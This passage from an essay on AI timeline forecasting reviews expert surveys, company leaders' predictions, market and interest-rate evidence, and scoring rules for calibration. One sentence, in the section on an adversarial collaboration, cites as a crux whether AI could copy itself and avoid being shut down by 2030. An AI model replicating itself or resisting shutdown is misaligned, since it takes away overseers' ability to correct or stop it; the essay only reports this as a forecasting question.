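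The surveys show that the typical researcher has come to expect HLMI sooner. The questions have stayed much the same, so this shift is better evidence than any of the dates themselves. But a critic who wants to show that Kokotajlo is out of line with the surveys has to rely on a date, and the dates depend too much on how the question is asked. The difference between 2030 and 2042 is 12 years, while rewording the question moves the answer by 56 years and changing the format moves it by about 20. Anyone who uses the 2042 date to defend a short median has the same problem, since the occupation question would have given them 2098.

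The table also contains some very confident claims. Among people asked about every occupation, the median estimate of the chance of full automation within ten years was 0%. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so anyone who meant 0% literally could never learn that they were wrong. Most who gave that answer presumably meant "very unlikely", but if a forecaster with a median of 2030 has to explain their confidence, these respondents do too.

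### From answers to a headline date

AI Impacts turns each person's three answers into a full forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, a curve often used for waiting times. The curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of the answers but usually misses the third. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced these curves with others that pass through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed, so the poor fits for some individuals had little effect on it.

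AI Impacts then combines the curves by taking the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. The median is lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones, so his combined forecast is narrower. For full automation of labour by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities, but a few gave high ones that pull up the mean. By 2080 and 2100, the answers form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so the mean can be near 50% even though hardly anyone thinks the chance is 50%.

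The mean is also barely affected by how sure the sceptics are. If one person gives 1% and another gives 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person changes their answer to 0.1%, the mean only drops to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, which responds to ratios, would fall from 3.2% to 1%. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the survey because too many of the curves reach values indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and a single such value would determine the combined forecast. A forecaster who distrusts extreme answers may prefer the mean anyway, because it limits their effect.

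Adamczewski also recommends reporting the dates by which the event is 20% and 80% likely instead of a median, and combining the task and occupation answers so that readers can't pick the one they like. Writers who cite the 2023 survey do seem to pick. Of the 20 citing works he looked at, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks (HLMI), one gave both, and none gave only the later date for occupations.

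| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2103 |

In Adamczewski's summary, experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That range covers 55 years, while the HLMI range covers 79 and the one for occupations covers almost 800. Pooling two groups who disagree by decades should widen the forecast, but it gets narrower because the median leaves out disagreement between people, just as Ben's forecast left out Ana and Carla. Adamczewski reports that disagreement separately, with the middle half of respondents giving anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. He also says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. Readers who saw only "2048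 to 2103" would not know that a quarter of the experts gave at least a 60% chance by 2048, or that the usual analysis gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people, including computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 covered AGI, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

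The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same article instead requires outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of such tasks.) Unlike HLMI, AGI under this definition doesn't require robots.

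The institute first asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did so before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

It would be easy to quote 2050 as the experts' AGI date, but that ignores the condition. If the panel had thought there was only a 10% chance of AGI this century, the conditional median could still have been 2050. To remove the condition, we can multiply each probability by 80%:

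- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2058. This estimate is approximate because it comes from multiplying the median answers to two questions, and different people may have given those answers.

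The panellists were also forecasting when they would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be well before or well after it actually does. If 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey think AGI is already here and the rest don't, it may take a while for a majority to think so.

Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misreport, too. In 2025 the institute asked what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario. It corrected the wording after criticism. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, titotal, who reviewed the *AI 2027* model, seems to have played a large part in that criticism. The two claims are very different, because someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives no chance to a majority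 choosing it. The 2026 question asks for the probability of a majority, so it avoids this confusion.

The same survey included a question closer to transformative AI than to AGI. It used a ten-level scale of technological impact devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10, which makes a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture. Superforecasters put that combined chance at 31.5%.

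The panel's 35% forecast for transformative AI is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians, since a few high answers raise an average. But both forecasts can be right, because AI might transform the world without beating nearly every professional at nearly everything. That is why Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects. The 35% is probably the right figure to cite from this panel against a short median for transformative AI.

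### Why the panel's dates are late

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest where it disagrees with people who have short medians. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours at the start of the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked when it would reach eight hours, which takes 2.4 doublings. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2028.

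The horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every four. Reaching it in 2030 means doubling every 18 months or more. If the horizon kept doubling at that slower pace, it would reach one work-year in about 2041 and 100 work-years in about 2051. So the experts' late date for AGI fits their forecast of the trend quite well. They only need to believe that METR's doublings are about to become much slower, not that there are things AI will never manage.

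That belief may be right, for the reasons Ord gives about spending and chip production. But early evidence went against it. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed, and both groups had expected only slightly more than that by the end of the year. In the panel's late-2025 survey, benchmark results had also outpaced most of the forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

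The panellists also disagree with each other. Sarma and colleagues report that when the institute asked in 2025 whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

Superforecasters used to expect AGI much later. In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which people forecast when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists.

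| Group in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (about 30) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Specialists in AI (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The experts' median date was soon after 2050, and the superforecasters' was well into the second half of the century. By 2026, the median superforecaster's answers implied about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly twice what their counterparts had given for 2050 four years earlier. The comparison is loose because the definitions differ, with one question depending on a single philosopher and the other on a panel. The experts' 40% by 2050 is close to the 45.5% from 2022, so on these figures the change was mainly among the superforecasters.

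### Do these groups contradict short medians?

Some people in these surveys have short medians. Adamczewski's figures show that in the 2023 survey, about 15% of the respondents who named a year for HLMI gave it even odds of arriving within seven years. Among those who named a probability, about 15% gave it at least a 50% chance within ten years. HLMI includes physical work, so it is a harder target than the AI Kokotajlo has in mind. Far fewer respondents gave such early dates when asked about occupations, and it's hard to know how carefully any of them had thought about the question. But the dispute is at least partly among experts, which a median of 2042 doesn't show.

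The two sides' full distributions overlap more than their medians suggest. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord describes gives a 24% chance of a date after January 2037, and the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Each side therefore gives a 20 to 25% chance to roughly what the other side expects.

These two forecasts overlap, as almost any two broad forecasts do, but they give opposite answers to whether AGI will probably exist by the late 2030s. Kokotajlo's 76% by January 2037 is odds of about 3 to 1 in favour, while the panel's 20% by 2039 is 4 to 1 against. The odds differ by a factor of about 13, which is substantial but smaller than the factor of 37 that separated the cautious prior from a ten-year median.

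The surveys therefore count against a short median without showing that it is overconfident. Someone who has given the panel's view the weight it deserves and still has a median near 2030 must think the evidence favours early dates more strongly than the typical panellist does. They can't justify that median by raising the panel's 20% to account for METR's trend, because the panellists were forecasting that trend and had already taken it into account. Either the panel has misjudged the public evidence, for example by expecting the doublings to slow down too soon, or the forecaster knows something the panel doesn't.

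## Whether short forecasts rest on information that others lack

People who work at AI companies see some evidence months before everyone else, so a short median could rest partly on information the public lacks. But the expert panel's median is around 2058, and private evidence would have to shift a forecast by nearly three decades to explain the gap between that date and 2030. The evidence staff see early would probably shift it by a year or two.

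### How far ahead the laboratories are

Staff at an AI company may know how well its unreleased models perform, how fast its research is going, and which new training methods it plans to try. Release dates give a rough idea of how much earlier than outsiders they see the models themselves. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) lists the main releases of four leading laboratories. In 2025, Anthropic released four major versions of Claude between 24 February and 29 September, an average of 72 days apart. OpenAI's six releases between 31 January and 11 December were an average of 63 days apart.

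If a company already has its next model working when it releases the current one, its staff are two to two and a half months ahead of the public. If it has the next two, they are four or five months ahead. Some outsiders also get access before release, but usually not long before. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week early. Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for the staff's lead, and a year would be generous. Research plans can stay secret for longer, but a plan nobody has carried out is much weaker evidence than a working model.

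Seeing a model six months before its release changes an AGI forecast based on METR's time horizons only if the model is better or worse than expected from the trend, because anyone who extrapolates that trend already expects better models in six months. Each doubling of the model's time horizon beyond the trend moves the forecast date for AGI earlier by one doubling time.

| Unreleased model's horizon, compared with the trend | Date moves earlier if doublings take 4 months | If they take 7 months |
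|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times longer | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 times longer | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times longer | 27 months | 47 months |

Even at the slower pace, the hidden model would need a horizon more than a million times longer than the trend implies to move a forecast from 2042, the AI researchers' date for HLMI, to 2030. No company could keep such a large lead secret for long.

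Secret information about the pace of progress could change a forecast much more. The expert panel's forecasts implied that METR's horizon would double about every 18 months. At that rate, it would take 24 years to get from 3.1 hours to 100 work-years. If it doubled every four months, it would take just over five. So if only staff had solid evidence that the fast pace would last, that alone could justify a difference of almost two decades between their forecasts and other people's. But METR publishes its measurements of the pace. The main thing outsiders don't know is whether it will continue, and staff can't observe that either, though they may be better at guessing.

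The age of some short forecasts is another reason to doubt that secrets explain them. In January 2025, Dario Amodei was already forecasting extremely capable AI within two to three years. If his forecast depended on models that Anthropic hadn't yet released, the public had probably seen those models, or better ones, by the end of that year. Yet the expert panel's answers in spring 2026 still implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Kokotajlo is an even clearer case, because he had left OpenAI before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Anything he learned there about unreleased models is now well over a year old, and his median is still short.

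### What company leaders have forecast

Amodei made that forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he spoke of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", according to the Free Press Journal (2026). He has been fairly consistent since, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces his predicted dates through interviews with Axios and, most recently, *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*.

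| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | Two to three years | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Hassabis, December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | Around 2030, or possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. An AI could replace most office workers and still fail this test, so his forecast is bolder than one with the same dates that uses most other definitions.

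Between December and October, the middle of his range moved about four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. He ran Google DeepMind the whole time, so he also had inside knowledge when he forecast five to ten years. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with autonomous agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Customers can use many of these agents.

Even the direction of his earlier changes is unclear. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, gave his estimate as three to five years in October 2025, two months before he said five to ten. The Free Press Journal also notes that outlets disagree about what he said earlier in 2026. A listener shouldn't read much into the difference between "three to five" and "five to ten" when the same person uses both within a few months.

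None of these forecasts is strictly a median, because "two to three years" has no probability attached. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was even vaguer when he said that superintelligence might be "thousands of days" away, which could mean six years or 25.

### Knowledge, money and selection

Leaders of AI companies have a financial reason to say that AGI is close, since it helps them attract investors, customers and staff. In January 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz read it partly as a "positioning statement". The essay warns about AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, which Anthropic is trying to build, so the warning also advertises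 the company's product.

A motive like this makes a forecast weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chief executive would announce a short timeline with 90% probability if AGI were less than ten years away, and with 60% probability if it weren't. The announcement would then multiply the odds of AGI within ten years by only 1.5. For someone who started from Laplace's rule, that would raise the probability from 12% to 17%.

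Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. They were just as strong in December 2025, when Hassabis gave a forecast that would have disappointed investors who wanted quick returns. He has also said that he chose some of his urgent language for a different reason, to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. And many people with short timelines have no AI company to promote. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that after ChatGPT became available to the public, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, shortened their timelines from many decades to as little as five years.

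Selection could fill a company with people who have short medians, even if they knew nothing that outsiders don't. Suppose 10% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and they are five times as likely as other researchers to join a leading laboratory. They would then make up 36% of its staff, or 69% if they were 20 times as likely to join. Such selection may explain some of the early dates in the Anthropic survey.

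Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This suggests that inside information does not settle the question. Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, gave transformative AGI by 2043 less than a 1% chance. He may have been badly wrong, but he had access to much of the same information as his colleagues.

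Selection also works in the other direction, though critics mention this less often. Researchers who think AGI is a fantasy are unlikely to spend their careers at a company that exists to build it, and may instead stay in universities, where conference surveys are more likely to include them. A survey of academics is therefore not a neutral standard for measuring the bias of company staff.

The case for a short timeline is also easy to make from public information. Hastings-Woodhouse uses METR's trend, the speed at which AI masters new benchmarks, the prospect of automating AI research, and the fact that other people's forecasts keep getting shorter. She adds an Epoch AI estimate that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. That is about the same jump as from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. She also gives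 the opposing arguments. Readers may find her case unconvincing, but they can check every part of it.

### When inside evidence comes out

Some internal evidence eventually becomes public, so we can see how much it changes forecasts. This evidence has been mixed. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. METR later investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But Naam found that on OpenAI's own research tasks, AI had improved far more slowly between June and October than METR's public trend implied.

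These findings can all be true because they measure different things. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's time. If AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would finish projects only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. The claim "AI writes most of our code" is therefore much weaker evidence about the pace of research than it seems. METR's estimate matters more for timelines because it is an estimate of the pace itself. OpenAI's tasks show what AI can do on a particular set of research problems, and a company can speed up its research without being able to hand whole problems to AI.

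METR's investigation is probably the best test of how much inside evidence matters, because it drew on unpublished material and was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its forecast in November. The expected date for AI able to replace a company's human researchers moved one to two years earlier, from about the start of 2029 (Kokotajlo's August median) to some time in 2027.

The objection is partly right about this forecast, because the AI Futures Project's reasons for saying 2027 rather than 2029 depend on evidence that readers can't fully check. But the August forecast was already short, and it rested mainly on public trends and the forecasters' own judgement.

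The same news could move a later forecast by more years. If progress has doubled in speed and stays that way, the remaining wait halves, so a 5-year wait becomes two and a half years and a 24-year wait becomes 12. Even then, someone with a late median would need to believe several more things to move it to 2030.

### Two groups who exchanged arguments for eight weeks

If people disagreed because one side had facts or arguments that the other lacked, sharing them should narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which was about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation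 never recovers.

The institute recruited 22 people, 11 on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

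| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still more than 160 times as high at the end. The arguments contributed little even to that small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

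The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress on many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, was a weak crux.

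Most of the disagreement seemed to come from different views of what is normal. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. Neither side could have settled these differences by showing the other a document it hadn't seen.

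This is fairly good evidence that hidden facts weren't causing the disagreement about risk, but it applies less clearly to timelines. Both groups gave about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that beats humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Their forecasts of when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart, so most of that gap must concern what happens after powerful AI exists. The study also had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and a participant with secrets from an AI company could not have shared them.

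### The argument from interest rates

Another way to look for information that isn't public is to check financial markets, because people who have it can make money by trading on it. After the United States announced its first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that the share prices of lithium producers had risen by 461%, while those of companies producing radioactive metals had hardly moved. He correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, which was still a secret, and his employer suppressed his paper about it. If AI researchers, or investors who talk to them, had strong evidence that transformative AI was close, one might expect prices to reflect it too.

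Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best price to look at is the long-term real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in 20 years have even less reason to save. In both cases, lenders become scarcer and borrowers have to offer them more. The simplest version of this is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

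r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (partly because they might not live to see it), θ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that varies from year to year, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Chow and colleagues use 1% for ρ and 1 for θ. If people expect 2% growth, the real rate should be 3%. If they are certain of 30% growth, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well, it should be 31%.

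Because nobody is certain, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built a version with probabilities in an earlier essay. In it, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that everyone dies. They calculated how much each forecast should raise the real interest rate on a 30-year loan, compared with a world in which nobody expects such AI.

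| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 13 points |

The last two figures are close to the yearly chance of AI arriving, which is about 7% for a ten-year median and 13% for a five-year one. This is because a lender who is repaid in 30 years gets little benefit from the money if AI has already made everyone rich, and none if it has killed everyone. The repayment is valuable mainly if AI hasn't arrived by then, so the lender wants compensation for the chance that it has. For the same reason, the 15% figure hardly matters. Changing it from 0% to 100% raised the main estimate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

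"AGI and the EMH" reports that the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and that no real rate in its data had ever gone above 5%. It concludes that investors were giving very little probability to transformative AI within ten years. Either the investors were right, or anyone with a short median could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise.

A broad forecast implies a smaller rise in the rate than a narrow one with the same median, because it gives a higher chance that transformative AI takes more than 30 years. On a rough version of this calculation, a four-year median with a constant yearly chance implies a rise of about 15 percentage points, while the broad four-year forecast described earlier, with its 80% interval of 0.8 to 20 years, implies about nine. A nine-point rise is still far larger than any that has been observed, so making the forecast broader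 isn't enough to answer the argument.

Real interest rates have risen since 2020, but by much less than a short median forecast would imply. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study r*, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of r* have risen by about one percentage point. Even if AI accounted for that entire rise, it would imply only roughly a 20% chance of transformative AI within two decades under Chow and colleagues' model. Small changes in rates are also hard to attribute to a particular cause. The 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

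### Could investors expect AI while rates stay low?

Investors might be wrong, though Chow and colleagues think this unlikely because so much money is at stake. If long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, American government bonds alone are overpriced by about $1 trillion. But it is hard to profit from knowing this. Rates may fall before they rise, and someone who bet with borrowed money may have to exit before the rise. If AI suddenly kills everyone, the bet never pays. So a few thousand well-informed people could hold short medians for years without moving the market for American government debt, which is one of the largest in the world.

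A bigger problem with using Chow and colleagues' result against short medians in general is that they define transformative AI as AI that causes growth of 30% a year or human extinction. Kokotajlo's median is for AI that matches top experts at mental work, and Hassabis's dates are for human-level cognition. Someone could expect either of these by 2030 and also expect factories, regulators and customers to hold growth to 5% for another 15 years. Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors don't expect an economic explosion soon, but much weaker evidence about AGI that takes a long time to change the economy.

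Uncertainty can keep rates low too. If people aren't sure how fast consumption will grow, they save in case things go badly. When growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this subtracts a term from the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ² × (variance of growth)

With θ at 1, an extra five points of expected growth would normally raise the rate by five points, but a standard deviation of growth of about 32 percentage points would cancel that rise. With θ at 3, a standard deviation of about 18 points would cancel the corresponding rise. Normal economies are far steadier than that, but an economy about to automate most work might not be.

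Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result from the enormous sums technology companies are investing in AI. They find that the investment makes sense if expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, with a lot of risk. In their model, the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points, so an economist who looked only at interest rates would miss most of the expected growth.

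Interest rates also depend on who gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. In models of this type, the gains go to people who own risky assets. Households that depend on wages may expect to become poorer, so they save more and accept a low return on safe bonds. Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, replying that prices reflect the wishes of the wealthy more than those of the poor, and that 30% growth would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. Growth in Maresca's model is only 11%, so that reply doesn't fully answer his argument.

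The logic could also fail if being richer doesn't make people value an extra dollar much less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI mostly brings new products that people badly want, such as a treatment that adds 30 healthy years, they have good reason to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that good AI wouldn't raise rates in this case, though expected extinction still would. They accept the same for people who care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours.

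Of these objections, the distinction between AGI and explosive growth is the strongest defense of short medians, because it doesn't require investors to be foolish or the economics to be wrong. Forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 and an economic explosion soon afterwards can't use this defense, so they have to argue that investors are mistaken or that one of the other mechanisms is very strong.

### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

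If the simple theory were right, interest rates would rise whenever investors got good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using the yields on US government bonds (the interest rates investors earn by holding them) around each of 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They found that yields fell after the releases. At some maturities the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted about six weeks.

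Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, falls as extreme as the real ones would happen by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds they looked at. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which most economists wouldn't count as significant.

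They then separated good news from bad by checking whether the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The fall in yields came mostly from the 17, and in the shorter window such a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13.

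Yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and Andrews and Farboodi suggest this may be because outside experts already had access to some of the models. If so, investors were getting inside information about a model two or three weeks early, which is valuable for trading bonds but adds almost nothing to a forecast about the 2030s.

They take the results as a sign that investors take transformative AI seriously, but the direction is hard to explain. Under the simple theory, an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to become less hopeful about growth after impressive releases. They might have become less afraid of extinction, though better models don't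 obviously justify that either.

Yields could also fall while investors expect more growth. Maresca's model offers one explanation, and government debt offers another. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions the pessimistic reading, and its co-authors have argued elsewhere that good AI news makes the government's finances look healthier. Government bonds then seem safer, so investors accept a lower yield. The type of release may matter as well. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

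The effect may be smaller than it looks. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, yields would have fallen by three points in total. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in r* over three-day windows around AI releases and found a total fall of only 0.23 to 0.35 points. These much shorter windows would miss a slow reaction, but longer windows also include more news unrelated to AI.

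Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said he had raised his estimate of r* modestly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would leave room for lower rates. In March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) still discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

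This confusion weakens the argument against short medians. Low interest rates are evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI only if expecting it would raise rates, and the best direct evidence so far suggests it would lower them. The inference is safest for extreme expectations. If most investors believed there was an even chance of 30% growth or extinction within five years, it is hard to see why they would still lend money for 30 years at a real return of around 2%.

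## How to measure calibration on an event that happens once

Bond prices can't show whether short medians are overconfident, so it makes sense to check the forecasters themselves. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Anyone can check this by counting how many of those days were rainy. Nobody can do the same for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and it hasn't yet.

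In their largely machine-written RAND report, Sarma and colleagues call this the calibration problem. They add that most older predictions about AI were informal and had vague targets, and that nobody tracked them systematically.

Some thinkers have doubted that a one-off event can have a probability. As Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain, others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that its probability depends on which other events you group it with. Tomorrow's weather will also happen only once, but we have a good idea of which other days resemble it. It is much less clear which other forecasts should be grouped with a forecast of AGI.

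Even the arrival of AGI might not settle who was right, since 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought it already existed. Older forecasts can also be hard to judge. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by Luke Muehlhauser, quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. A forecaster can avoid such disputes by naming a judge in advance, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament did with Nick Bostrom. But then the forecast is partly about how the judge will think and whether he will still be willing to answer.

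A forecast can also change when the event happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could attract money that speeds up the work, or alarm governments into stopping it. The AI Futures forecasters avoid part of this problem by assuming no deliberate slowdown, but if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to score those forecasts.

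### Scoring a single probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If that probability is q, the penalty is −log₂ q bits. For example, the penalty is one bit if the forecaster gave the outcome 50%, and two bits if the forecaster gave it 25%.

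Under both rules, a forecaster expects the smallest penalty when she reports the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event is 70% likely. The table gives her expected penalty for different forecasts under each rule, and under a simpler rule that takes the plain difference between f and x.

| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
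| 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 bits | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 1.10 bits | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the first two rules, she does best by reporting the 70% she believes. Statisticians call such rules proper. The plain difference is not proper, because it would reward her for claiming to be certain.

The two proper rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. The Brier penalty for a single forecast never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite. For this reason, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors had to treat every 0% as 1% in their study of political forecasts, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). The forecasts of AI researchers who gave full automation no chance within ten years would need the same adjustment.

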